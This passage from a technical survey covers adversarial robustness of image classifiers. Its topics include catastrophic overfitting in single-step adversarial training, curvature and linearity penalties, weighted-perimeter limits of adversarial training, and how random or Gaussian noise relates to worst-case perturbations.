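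Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested whether FGSM's problem is a lack of variety, since it only produces corners of the l-infinity ball, by forcing ten-step PGD to use corners as well. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD, so corners are harmless if the search finds good ones. Shortening the FGSM step from 8/255 to 7/255 did help, raising robust accuracy from 36.35% to 45.35% when training was stopped before the collapse. They argue that starting from a random point, a popular remedy, works mainly because it also shortens the average perturbation. With a random start, training succeeded up to 9/255 instead of 6/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was again 0%.

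After the collapse, the loss looks similar to the cosine example. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) varied the length of the FGSM step when testing a collapsed network. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. The network had fitted only the step length used in training, and the loss rose and fell within that step. Their proposed remedy adjusts the range of step lengths during training according to how nonlinear the loss has become.

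The training loss barely changes when a network loses its robustness. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a network every 100 batches as it collapsed. Between two consecutive checkpoints, robust accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%, and the cosine between the training attack and the PGD attack fell from 0.82 to 0.00. Pan also moved the weights in a straight line from their running average, which was still robust, to their collapsed values. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along the way, but robust accuracy fell by 69% to 77%. A single-step objective at 8/255 therefore hardly distinguishes a fairly stable network from an unstable one, so minimizing it does little to move the network back toward stability.

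Single-step training can still collapse with newer recipes. In a control experiment for *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), one of three otherwise identical runs collapsed. The other two reached 49.34% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks.

### Penalties on curvature

Since a bound on curvature restores the agreement between gradient and worst-case change, one remedy is to penalise curvature directly. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, worked out how much it matters when the loss is approximately quadratic. Let c be the rise in loss needed to change the label, g the l2 length of the loss gradient, and ν the largest curvature in any direction. The distance to the nearest point with a different label is then at least

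(g/ν) × (√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1).

When c = 1 and the gradient g = 1, the guaranteed distance is about 1 if there is almost no curvature, and halving the gradient doubles it. If the curvature ν is 100, the distance is only 0.13, and removing the gradient raises it to just 0.14. Once curvature dominates, further smoothing at the input therefore adds very little to the guaranteed distance.

Adversarial training appears to reduce curvature as a side effect. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 network for 20 more epochs on adversarial examples, the second derivatives of its loss shrank sharply. Simple attacks also became nearly as effective as complex ones, as expected for a more linear loss. At a perturbation size of 4/255, the original network's accuracy was 38.0% under FGSM and 0.2% under 20-step PGD, compared with 61.0% and 56.9% after the extra training.

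To test whether low curvature causes the robustness, they trained networks with a curvature penalty and no adversarial examples. The penalty compares the loss gradient at x with the gradient a short distance h away, in a direction where curvature tends to be high:

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖² / h²

Here ℓ is the loss and z is the direction. The distance h has to be finite because many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. These networks are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives don't measure how sharply the score bends between pieces. With this penalty, a standard network reached 36.3% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training and 0.0% for ordinary training. A wider network reached 41.4%, compared with 45.8% for adversarial training. Low curvature therefore seems to account for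 much of the benefit of adversarial training, though the penalty also changes other properties of the network.

A penalty at sampled points still leaves M unknown. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) instead computes an upper bound on the curvature of the whole network from its layers and penalises that bound. If each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the bound is the sum of the layers' curvature constants. This gives a value of M that holds at every input, but it requires smooth activation functions in place of ReLUs.

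### Penalties on departures from linearity

One can also measure the expansion's error directly at the epsilon of interest. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) defines γ(ε, x) as the largest gap between the true loss at x + δ and its first-order prediction, over all perturbations δ of size up to epsilon. For any such δ, the loss changes by at most |δ · ∇ℓ(x)| + γ. This bound uses γ in place of Mε²/2, so it needs no second derivatives.

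Qin and colleagues measured γ on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 while training networks with different numbers of PGD steps. With one or two steps, γ was around 10 and robust accuracy was 0.0%. That γ is very large compared with the loss itself, which is about 0.7 when the correct class has a probability of one half. With four or more steps, γ was around 0.1 and robust accuracy was about 46%.

They then added γ and the size of the first-order change to the training objective. Under their strongest attack on CIFAR-10, a network trained this way kept 51.13% accuracy, compared with 48.79% for adversarial training. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, this method kept 47.0% accuracy at 4/255 under a somewhat weaker attack, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training. It also took 7 hours to train instead of 36.

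Penalising γ alone also worked, even though γ does not directly measure the size of the gradient. With only two search steps and no gradient term, a CIFAR-10 network reached 44.50%, while adversarial training with two steps gave 0%. This is because the usual classification loss is a curved function of the scores. If the scores change a lot within the ball, the loss curves too, so a loss that is nearly linear over the ball must also be fairly flat. For example, if γ is 0.1 and the correct class has a predicted probability of 0.8, the first-order change is at most about 0.5, apart from a correction that Qin and colleagues expect to be small.

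This success doesn't support average smoothness as Belkin and colleagues define it. Computing γ requires searching each epsilon-ball for the perturbation with the largest error. The penalty averages over inputs, but for each input it uses a worst case at a finite distance.

Some penalties take less computation because they replace the search with random points. Andriushchenko and Flammarion penalise a low cosine between the gradients at x and at a random point in the ball, which prevented the collapse of FGSM training on CIFAR-10 even at 16/255. For ReLU networks, Jin and Rinard add a related penalty to their smoothness penalty. They choose a random corner of the l-infinity ball and the opposite corner, and penalise differences in which units are active at the two. If the same units were active throughout the ball, the network would be a single linear function there and the expansion would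 be exact. But a match between two opposite corners guarantees linearity only on the line between them, which passes through the image.

### How linear trained networks are

Recent measurements suggest that 8/255 is far outside the range where the gradient gives an accurate prediction. In *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) tested seven widely used image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into features that a classifier can use to predict a label. They moved 1,000 ImageNet images in random directions and recorded the distance at which the change in the features first differed from the first-order prediction by more than 10%. They measured distance in grey levels, where one grey level is a root-mean-square change of 1/255 per pixel value, so an l-infinity perturbation that changes every value by the full 8/255 has a size of 8 grey levels.

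The median distance at which the prediction failed was between 0.05 and 0.31 grey levels, so a perturbation of 8 grey levels is roughly 25 to 160 times too large for the prediction to hold. In most encoders, this distance was smaller than the typical error from rounding pixel values to whole numbers. The prediction failed at even smaller distances in the most sensitive direction, where the median for four encoders was at or below 0.0066 grey levels, the smallest distance tested.

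Whether the gradient overestimates or underestimates the effect of a step also depends on the step's direction. In the direction with the largest predicted effect, the features moved much less than predicted, with a squared change of at most 3.2% of the prediction for a step of about one grey level. In random directions, they typically moved further than predicted for small steps and less far for larger ones.

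Training can shorten the linear range. For one architecture, the median distance was 13.2 grey levels with random initial weights and 0.12 after training. A perturbation of 8 grey levels was therefore smaller than the median distance before training but much larger than it afterward.

At very short distances, the gradient remains useful for ordinary classifiers. Szymkowiak and colleagues also examined DeepFool, an attack that steps to where the decision boundary would be if the network were linear. On four ImageNet classifiers, the median first step was 0.06 to 0.13 grey levels long, and the relevant difference in scores moved by 66% to 94% of the predicted amount. The step changed the label for only 8.5% to 39.4% of images, because most steps fell slightly short of the boundary. Ordinary networks are therefore so unstable that we can detect much of the problem from their gradients. The first-order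 prediction becomes less reliable once training has made those gradients small.

Adversarial training didn't extend the linear range in random directions. For networks trained against l2 perturbations of increasing size, the median distance stayed between 0.20 and 0.23 grey levels. This seems to conflict with the lower curvature that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found and with the low γ of networks trained with enough PGD steps, but γ is an absolute error in the loss, while Szymkowiak and colleagues measure error relative to the size of the predicted change. If training shrinks the gradient and the error in proportion, γ falls but the relative error stays the same. The absolute error matters more for stability because it limits how far the loss can move.

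The relative error matters when comparing networks by the gradient. Over the range of training perturbations, the squared change that the gradient predicts in random directions fell by a factor of about 1,700, while the largest ratio of actual to predicted squared change rose from 2.6 to 658. Combining these medians suggests that the peak squared response per unit of distance fell by a factor of only about 7. This estimate is rough because the peaks occur at different distances, but it implies that average smoothness at the images greatly overstates the drop in the features' response to larger steps.

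## What does the small-epsilon limit say about predicted labels?

Scores change gradually, but a label either changes or stays the same, so shrinking epsilon affects labels differently. An input at distance r from the decision boundary keeps its label for every epsilon below r. For any classifier, every input off the boundary is therefore stable once epsilon is small enough. The boundary normally has probability zero, so every classifier looks perfectly stable when the limit is taken one input at a time.

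Classifiers differ in how quickly their boundary mass, the probability of an unstable input, goes to zero with epsilon. Suppose inputs fall uniformly between 0 and 1. One classifier switches its label once in that interval, and another switches it 100 times at evenly spaced points. At epsilon = 0.001, the boundary mass is 0.002 for the first classifier and 0.2 for the second. Their ratio stays at 100 as epsilon shrinks.

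### How fast boundary mass shrinks

Take a small, nearly flat piece of the decision boundary with area a, and let ρ be the data density there. In the l2 norm, the points within ε of this piece fill a layer that extends ε to either side. The layer has a volume of about 2εa and a probability of about 2εaρ. Adding up all the pieces gives

boundary mass ≈ 2ε × ∫ ρ dS,

where the integral runs over the decision boundary. This integral is the weighted perimeter, the surface area of the boundary with each piece weighted by the data density there.

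To check the formula, suppose the inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution on a line and the label changes at 0. The boundary is a single point, so the weighted perimeter is the density there, 0.3989. At ε = 0.1 the formula gives a boundary mass of 0.0798, close to the exact value of 0.0797, but at ε = 1 it gives 0.80 and the exact value is 0.68. If the label changes at 2, where the density is 0.054, the boundary mass at ε = 0.1 falls to about 0.011. A classifier can therefore become more stable either by shortening its boundary or by moving it to where data are scarce.

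Under l-infinity perturbations, the thickness of the layer depends on the boundary's orientation. A perturbation can move an input towards the boundary by up to ε times the l1 norm of the boundary's unit normal. That is ε if the boundary depends on a single pixel value, but about 55ε if it depends equally on all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. The weight in the perimeter therefore has to include this l1 norm, which is the dual of the l-infinity norm.

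The formula holds for a fixed classifier as ε goes to zero, but it may be accurate only when ε is extremely small. The spiked classifier from the unit cube assigns label A inside 729 balls of radius 5 × 10⁻⁷, whose total surface area is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁹. The ramp's boundary is a unit square with area 1. At ε = 0.1, the formula gives the correct boundary mass of 0.2 for the ramp, but only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the spiked classifier, even though every input in the cube is unstable. It becomes accurate for the spikes only when ε is well below their radius. Ranking classifiers by weighted perimeter would therefore lead to the same mistake as ranking them by average smoothness at a fixed ε.

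### Adversarial training as a penalty on perimeter

When the loss simply counts errors, adversarial training penalises something close to boundary mass. Under this 0-1 loss, a classifier's ordinary risk is the probability that it gets an input wrong. Its adversarial risk is the probability that it gets some point within ε of the input wrong. With two classes, an input adds to the adversarial risk either because the classifier already gets it wrong, or because the classifier gets it right but labels some point within ε differently. No input falls under both descriptions, so

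adversarial risk = ordinary risk + probability that an input is correct but within ε of the boundary.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) and *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees* (2024) both call the last term the boundary error. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, write it as ε times a nonlocal perimeter, so called because it depends on labels up to ε away. The identity holds exactly at every ε, for any way of measuring distance, and for finite training sets as well as continuous distributions.

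The boundary error is often about half the boundary mass. It includes only inputs of class 1 on the side of the boundary that the classifier assigns to class 1, and only inputs of class 0 on the other side. If both class densities are continuous, the layers of width ε on the two sides together contribute about ε times the total density per unit of boundary area, so the boundary error is about ε times the weighted perimeter. In the Gaussian example, if a coin toss decides each true label, the boundary error at ε = 0.1 is 0.0398.

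The boundary error counts only inputs that the classifier gets right, so it depends on accuracy as well as stability. If a classifier gets every input near its boundary wrong, its boundary error is zero even though all those inputs are unstable.

### The limit theorem

Bungert and Stinson proved that the nonlocal perimeter Gamma-converges to a weighted perimeter as ε goes to zero. They assume a bounded region, class densities that are bounded but may jump, and a total density that stays above some positive constant. Under Gamma-convergence, the limit assigned to a classifier is the lowest penalty attainable in the limit by any sequence of classifiers that approaches it. If the class densities are continuous, the weight is the total data density, as Bungert and Schmitt (2026) also note in *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation*. Where both densities jump, the weight can depend on which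 way the boundary faces.

A one-dimensional example shows why approaching sequences matter. The data, rescaled to a total probability of 1, are spread evenly from −1 to 1, with class 1 to the left of 0 and class 0 to the right. A classifier that switches at 0 makes no errors, so all inputs within ε of the switch count towards its boundary error. That error is ε, and dividing it by ε gives a nonlocal perimeter of 1. If the switch moves right by some δ larger than ε, the classifier misclassifies the inputs between 0 and δ. Only the inputs within ε to the right of the switch then count, and the nonlocal perimeter falls to 1/2. Because the shift can shrink along with ε, the theorem assigns the classifier that switches at 0 the lower value, 1/2, which is the data density there.

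Bungert and Stinson interpret such a shift as a preemptive, stabilising move that reduces the loss in adversarial training. In this example, however, the total loss does not fall, because the extra ordinary errors cancel or outweigh the reduction in the penalty. The adversarial risk is ε for a switch at 0 and (δ + ε)/2 after the shift, which is larger whenever δ exceeds ε.

### Which boundary adversarial training selects

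A Bayes classifier is one with the lowest possible ordinary risk, and there may be several. As ε shrinks, the penalty becomes small compared with any fixed difference in ordinary risk, so it only breaks ties between Bayes classifiers. Bungert and Stinson prove that, under one further condition, solutions of adversarial training have a subsequence that converges to a Bayes classifier with the smallest weighted perimeter.

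Suppose that between −1 and 1 both classes are equally common at every point, and the data become scarcer towards 0. Moving the classifier's switch point within that range doesn't change its ordinary risk. The boundary error is half the probability that a data point lies within ε of the switch point, so for small ε adversarial training puts the switch point near 0.

The further condition is that some Bayes classifier of minimal perimeter can reach its limiting perimeter through changes that cover a volume much smaller than ε. A smooth boundary and continuous densities are enough. Without continuity the selection can fail, as it does in an example from the paper. There, class 0 has density 3/16 from −2 to −1 and 2/16 from −1 to 1, while class 1 has density 2/16 from −1 to 1 and 5/16 from 1 to 2. A classifier that switches from class 0 to class 1 anywhere between −1 and 1 has an ordinary risk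 of 1/4. The limiting perimeter is 3/16 for a switch at −1 and 4/16 for a switch anywhere else in that range, which suggests that adversarial training would put the switch at −1.

The adversarial risk is lower when the switch is in the interior. It is 1/4 + 4ε/16 for a switch at 0 and 1/4 + 5ε/16 for a switch at −1. Reducing the perimeter to 3/16 requires moving the switch a further ε to the left, and the additional errors raise the risk to 1/4 + 6ε/16. The required change is as large as ε, so the theorem's condition does not hold, and adversarial training leaves the switch well inside the interval.

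### Data on a thin manifold

The limit theorem assumes that the data density is positive throughout the region, which is a serious restriction for images. If natural images lie exactly on the data manifold, the density is zero almost everywhere and the theorem does not apply. The split into ordinary risk and boundary error still holds, because it does not depend on a density.

The approximation for boundary mass can also fail completely when the data lie merely close to a surface. Suppose the data fill a flat strip in the plane, 1 long and 0.001 high, and the decision boundary runs parallel to the strip, 0.0005 above its upper edge. No data lie on the boundary, so its weighted perimeter is zero, and so is the approximate boundary mass. But every input is within 0.0015 of the boundary, so at ε = 0.01 the true boundary mass is 1. The approximation is correct here only for ε below 0.0005, where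 no input is unstable.

Estimating the perimeter from samples puts a lower bound on ε. Bungert and Stinson show that a version of the nonlocal perimeter that compares only sampled points has the same small-ε limit, provided ε stays well above the scale at which a graph of neighbours can become disconnected. That scale was about 0.66 in the earlier CIFAR-10 estimate, so the method needs perturbations so large that a small-ε approximation probably doesn't describe them.

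### Averaging over thresholds

The weighted perimeter concerns labels, and average smoothness concerns scores, but an exact formula connects them. Let f be a score between 0 and 1, and let P(t) be the weighted perimeter of the classifier that predicts class 1 when f exceeds t. The coarea formula states that, for a sufficiently regular score,

∫ ‖∇f‖ ρ dx = ∫₀¹ P(t) dt.

The left side is the average gradient norm, to the first power and in all directions, and the right side is the average perimeter over all thresholds.

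To see why, we can look at the thin layer where the score lies between t and t + dt. Its thickness is dt divided by the gradient norm, so integrating the gradient norm over the layer cancels the norm and leaves dt times the weighted area. For the ramp in the unit cube, the gradient norm is 1 everywhere, and every threshold gives a square of area 1. For the spiked score, both sides are about 3 × 10⁻⁹.

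A small average gradient norm therefore means that most thresholds give a small perimeter, but the threshold in use may be an exception. Let f(x) = 0.5 + 10⁻⁶ sin(1000x) on the interval from 0 to 1. Its average gradient norm is about 0.0006, but with a threshold of 0.5 the label changes about 318 times, and every input is unstable at ε = 0.002. Almost any other threshold gives a constant label.

Bungert and colleagues use a version of the formula that holds at a fixed ε. It replaces the gradient norm with the score's largest change within ε of each input, divided by ε, counting only rises for inputs of class 0 and only falls for inputs of class 1. The average of these values equals the average nonlocal perimeter over thresholds.

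This lets us search for scores instead of labels. If the ordinary loss is |f(x) − y|, it is also an average over thresholds, in this case of the 0-1 losses. The loss plus ε times the new penalty therefore equals the average adversarial risk of the classifiers obtained by thresholding f. This average is at least the smallest adversarial risk of any classifier, and it equals that minimum only if almost every threshold attains it. The problem for scores is convex, so every local minimum is global, and thresholding a solution at almost any level gives an optimal classifier.

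This result supports average smoothness as a target for stable labels, but in a rather different form from the one Jin and Rinard penalise. Like the penalty of Qin and colleagues, this form requires the worst case around each input. The optimisation problem is convex over all possible scores, but that convexity does not carry over to a neural network's weights. Bungert and Schmitt add that the usual gradient-based training of this objective is theoretically justified only if the worst point in each ball is unique, which they consider too strong an assumption for most real cases.

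### Why squared gradients have the wrong limit

Belkin and colleagues square the gradient norm, so it is no longer connected to the perimeter. With a sigmoid score f(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵏˣ) and a threshold of 0.5, the label changes at x = 0 for every k, but the score approaches a step from 0 to 1 as k grows.

The slope of this score is k f(1 − f). For large k, almost all of the rise happens close to 0, where the data density is about ρ(0). The average slope is therefore about ρ(0) times the total rise of 1, which is exactly the weighted perimeter. To average the squared slope, we can integrate over values of the score instead of over x:

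∫ (df/dx)² ρ dx ≈ ρ(0) ∫₀¹ k f(1 − f) df = k ρ(0)/6.

This grows without limit as k increases. The table gives the values for standard Gaussian inputs.

| Slope parameter k | Average gradient norm | Mean squared gradient | Boundary mass at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.393 | 0.66 | 0.0797 |
| 100 | 0.399 | 6.65 | 0.0797 |
| 1,000 | 0.399 | 66.5 | 0.0797 |

The three scores agree on the label of every input, so their labels are equally stable. The average gradient norm barely changes between them and approaches the weighted perimeter of 0.3989. The mean squared gradient differs by a factor of 100, so penalising it would favour the gentlest curve even though its labels are no more stable.

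A squared penalty does give an upper bound on the average perimeter over thresholds, because the average gradient norm is never larger than the square root of the mean squared gradient. For k = 1,000, however, that bound is 8.2, about twenty times the true value, and it gets looser as the score becomes sharper. Jin and Rinard's claim that the two properties converge for small epsilon can therefore hold for labels only with the first power of the gradient, and only as an average over thresholds.

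### How far the boundary moves

Adversarial training at a positive ε may produce a classifier with a shorter boundary but more errors than the Bayes classifier. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) bounds the Hausdorff distance between the two classifiers, which here is the furthest that any point in either classifier's class 1 region lies from the other's. This distance is at most a constant times √ε if the Bayes boundary may have corners, and at most a constant times ε if the boundary is smooth.

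The theorem's assumptions rule out ties. Total density is positive everywhere, the class densities are continuous, and the difference between them grows at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary. This leaves only one Bayes classifier, so the theorem is about how fast convergence happens, not which of several Bayes classifiers is selected.

The proof compares the classifier with one that has a ball cut out of its class 1 region. Suppose that region extends a distance D into an area where class 0 is more common. Cutting out a ball of radius about D reduces the error by an amount proportional to D per unit of volume. It also creates new boundary, which adds about ε/D to the adversarial risk per unit of volume, because a small ball has a large surface relative to its volume. If D is much larger than √ε, the cut lowers the adversarial risk, so the original classifier wasn't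 optimal. Next to a smooth boundary, a ball of fixed size fits, so the new boundary adds only about ε per unit of volume, and D can be at most of order ε.

A right-angled corner shows why √ε is probably the best possible rate. Rounding it off at scale r shortens the boundary by about 0.43r, which saves an amount proportional to εr. The clipped area is proportional to r², and the difference between the class densities there is proportional to r, so the added errors are proportional to r³. The saving exceeds these errors until r is of order √ε. Morris and colleagues present this calculation as heuristic because it compares only one family of rounded corners.

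The best earlier bound was proportional to ε^(1/(d+2)) in d dimensions. With d = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, that factor is 0.999, while √ε is 0.18. The new exponents do not depend on the dimension, but the constants do. The argument for boundaries with corners gives a bound proportional to √(dε), which is about 9.8 for these values. The maximum distance between two images in the l-infinity norm is 1, so unless the remaining constant is small, the theorem does not restrict a CIFAR-10 classifier at the usual ε. A version for finite training sets has the same rates, but the number of samples it requires grows exponentially with the dimension.

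### Two-layer networks

The results so far allow any classifier at all. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, prove a limit theorem for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained on finite samples. Their objective consists of the ordinary loss, ε times the average worst rise or fall described above, and weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights. As the sample and the hidden layer grow, ε and the strength of weight decay go to zero in proportion to each other. A subsequence of the optimal networks then converges to a score that has the lowest ordinary loss and, among such scores, minimises

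∫ ‖∇f‖\* ρ dx + α[f].

The integral is the average dual norm of the gradient, again to the first power. The term [f] is the least weight decay with which a network of this type, possibly infinitely wide, can represent f. α is the limiting ratio of the two penalties.

Weight decay helps control spikes. In a network with one hidden layer, the Lipschitz constant in the l2 norm is at most half the sum of the squared weights, excluding biases. Bounding this sum therefore limits the slope everywhere, including at unsampled points. The theorem in effect combines an average penalty with a worst-case bound, though the bound may be far too loose to guarantee stability at a given ε.

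The theorem also assumes continuous class densities and a positive total density throughout the region, which again excludes data on a thin manifold. It does not cover deep networks, and its objective matches that of standard adversarial training only for special losses.

Lunk and colleagues illustrate boundary selection with points in a square of side 2. In an inner square of side 1, both labels are equally likely. Elsewhere the more likely label has a probability of 90%, so no classifier can exceed 80% accuracy. With 1,000 training points, ordinary training produced a jagged boundary across the inner square, while their method and adversarial training produced much shorter ones. For sample sizes from 100 to 10,000, the sum of the average gradient norm and the weight-decay term was orders of magnitude smaller with their method than with ordinary training.

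Training against l2 perturbations gave a roughly diagonal boundary across the inner square, while training against l-infinity perturbations gave pieces parallel to the axes. Lunk and colleagues attribute this difference to the l1 norm, which favours gradients with few large entries. But the limiting perimeter alone does not explain the axis-parallel pieces. A diagonal across the inner square has length √2 and weight √2 per unit length, for a total of 2, which is the same as the total for a path along two sides. Some other part of the objective, or the finite ε, must favour the axis-parallel path.

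They trained networks with 4,096 hidden units to distinguish photographs of frogs and ships in CIFAR-10. Their method and adversarial training both produced more robust networks than ordinary training. They also measured how unevenly the gradient is spread over the pixel values, on a scale from 0 (all entries equally large) to 1 (a single nonzero entry). The unevenness was about 0.12 for ordinary training, 0.22 for their method and 0.20 for adversarial training.

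Deeper networks behaved similarly, although the theorem does not cover them. Adversarial training at small ε on all ten CIFAR-10 classes kept accuracy close to that of ordinary training but substantially lowered the average l1 norm of the gradient. The same was true of ImageNet networks. Weight decay alone produced no robustness on CIFAR-10. Training against the worst perturbation also made the networks smoother on average, which supports one direction of the connection. The experiments did not test whether penalizing the average gradient directly would make a network stable.

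## Do random perturbations show what the worst one would do?

Finding the worst perturbation of an image requires a search that computes a new gradient at every step, whereas drawing a random perturbation takes almost no computation. For a linear score, random perturbations are enough to work out the worst one, after correcting for the number of dimensions. For other scores, the error rate under random noise gives no useful bound on the distance to the nearest error.

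### The square-root-of-d gap

When a classifier thresholds a linear score f(x) = w·x + b at zero, and an input is at l2 distance r from the decision boundary, the worst step is the shortest one that reaches the boundary, which has length r and is parallel to w. A step at an angle θ to this one moves the input toward the boundary by only cos θ times the step's length, so it must be r/cos θ long to reach the boundary.

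In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to w. The squared coordinates of a random unit vector add up to 1, so by symmetry each of the d squares averages 1/d. If the first axis points along w, the first coordinate is cos θ, so its typical size is 1/√d. A random step must therefore be about √d times longer than the worst step, a factor of 55 for CIFAR-10 images. For the median direction the factor is 82, even if the step can go either way along it.

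Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, established this kind of separation for linear classifiers. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, then studied the cases between the two extremes. They choose m directions at random and look for the worst step within the space they span. For a linear score, this step is about √(d/m) times longer than the worst step overall. When d is 3,072, the factor falls from about 55 with one random direction to about 10 with 31, which is 1% of d.

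### Random corners of the l-infinity ball

A random corner of the l-infinity ball moves every pixel value by epsilon, up or down with equal probability. If s is the list of signs, the squared difference in score between that corner and the opposite one is

(f(x + εs) − f(x − εs))² = 4ε²(w·s)².

Expanding (w·s)² gives the squared weights plus cross terms wᵢwⱼsᵢsⱼ. The cross terms average to zero because the signs are independent, so the squared difference averages 4ε²‖w‖₂². A random corner therefore typically changes the score by ε‖w‖₂, while the worst corner changes it by ε‖w‖₁.

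Two scores can have the same average over corner pairs but very different worst cases. Suppose one score depends on a single pixel value with weight 1, and another depends equally on all 3,072 values with weight 1/55 each. Both weight vectors have an l2 norm of about 1, so each average is about 4ε². At ε = 8/255, the worst change is 0.031 for the first score and 1.74 for the second. Sampling more corners would not help, because a random corner has a probability below 10⁻¹⁶⁶ of raising the second score by even half of 1.74.

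For a curved score and a small step, the gradient takes the place of w. Random corners then measure the gradient's l2 norm, which a squared-gradient penalty over all directions keeps small. This penalty directly limits the typical response to small random noise, but the worst l-infinity response can still be up to 55 times as large.

Comparing opposite corners, as Jin and Rinard's second penalty also does, can miss a change completely when the steps are longer. The earlier score 1 − cos(100x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to about 2 at both 8/255 and −8/255, so the difference between the two ends is zero.

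*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) analyses noise drawn uniformly from a whole ball instead of from its corners. In the l-infinity ball, the noise in each pixel has variance ε²/3, so the typical change in a linear score falls to ε‖w‖₂/√3. If all the weights are equal, the worst change is 96 times larger than this.

### Curved boundaries

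A random step travels about √d × r almost parallel to the boundary before reaching it, so the linear result holds only if the boundary stays nearly flat over that distance. A surface with radius of curvature R departs from its tangent plane by about dr²/(2R) over the same distance. This gap is small compared with r only if R is much larger than dr/2.

The theorem Fawzi and colleagues proved in 2016 has a condition of the same form. Their R is the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary from either side, at the point where that radius is smallest. For one random direction, R must be more than 5d times r, or over 15,000 times r for CIFAR-10. If r is 0.2, R must be more than 3,000, but no two images are more than about 55 apart. With m random directions, the requirement is roughly m times weaker.

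Real networks came close to the prediction for a flat decision boundary. The 2016 experiments compared the shortest successful step in a random subspace with the shortest in any direction for four image classifiers. For subspaces whose dimension m was between a quarter and a hundredth of the full dimension d, the average ratio was within 10% of the predicted √(d/m). In one ImageNet example, random noise and the shortest successful step in a ten-dimensional random subspace both made a network label a photograph of a cauliflower as an artichoke. The noise was plainly visible, but the other perturbation was much harder to see.

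These results are compatible with the strong nonlinearity that Szymkowiak and colleagues measured in image encoders, because a boundary can be flat even if the score is far from linear, as with a sigmoid of a linear function. But the systematic comparison went no lower than a hundredth of the dimensions. For an ImageNet network, that still leaves about 1,500 directions to search, so the comparison is weaker evidence about purely random steps.

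### Error rates in Gaussian noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, turned the linear relation into a prediction that they could test. If one adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, the part of the noise that points at the boundary is also Gaussian with standard deviation σ. When a share p of the noisy copies are errors, the boundary must therefore be at distance

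r = −σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.1 and p = 1%, r is 0.23. The noisy copies themselves lie about 5.54 from a CIFAR-10 image, because their distance grows with √d. An error rate of 1% at a distance of 5.54 thus implies an error more than 20 times closer.

Ford and colleagues compared this prediction with the nearest errors that PGD could find on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For most test images, the distance to the nearest error was close to the linear prediction, whether the network had ordinary, noise-augmented or adversarial training. The adversarially trained network differed most from the prediction, with errors further away than expected. These results suggest that an ordinary network's adversarial examples are about as close as its errors in noise would predict.

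For a single image, the prediction can be far off, because the frequency of one wrong label in noise is a poor guide to how close the others are. With σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. From that rate, the formula predicts that the nearest poodle error is 0.246 away, and an attack found one at 0.189. But an attack that could target any wrong label found an error at 0.024, where the network labelled the image an indri (a kind of lemur).

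Noise tests also can't rule out nearby errors unless the error rate is extremely low. Under the linear formula with σ = 0.6, the error rate must be below 10⁻¹⁵ for there to be no error within a distance of 5, and nobody could check that by sampling. Actual error rates are far higher. A network that Ford and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images.

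Noise is more useful for exposing defences that don't work. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that kept attacks from finding errors by making gradients uninformative, without removing the errors. None of these defences improved accuracy in Gaussian noise.

The check can fail, because worst-case training can help against small perturbations while reducing accuracy in larger noise. The adversarially trained MNIST network of Madry and colleagues resists small l-infinity perturbations, apparently by applying a threshold to pixel values. In Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network.

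### What the isoperimetric inequality does and doesn't bound

One consequence of errors in noise holds for every classifier, however curved its boundary. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a share p of the noisy copies of an image are errors, and p is below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within

−σΦ⁻¹(p)

of an error. The formula is the same as before, but the distance now starts at a typical noisy copy instead of the clean image. For a flat boundary, the median distance from a noisy copy to an error equals this limit. Any other shape with the same error rate puts the errors at least as close to the typical copy.

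The bound doesn't apply to the clean image. Suppose a classifier is correct everywhere within 5.71 of a CIFAR-10 image and wrong everywhere farther away. With σ = 0.1, nearly all noisy copies lie between 5.3 and 5.8 from the image, and about 1% fall beyond 5.71. The median copy is about 0.17 from the nearest error, within the limit of 0.23, but the clean image is 5.71 from its nearest error.

An error can also be much closer to the clean image than the formula suggests. A tiny ball of misclassified inputs right next to the image makes the classifier unstable there at almost any epsilon, yet adds almost nothing to the error rate in noise. Randomized smoothing derives a guarantee for the clean image from noisy copies, but only for a new classifier that takes a vote among the original classifier's predictions on those copies.

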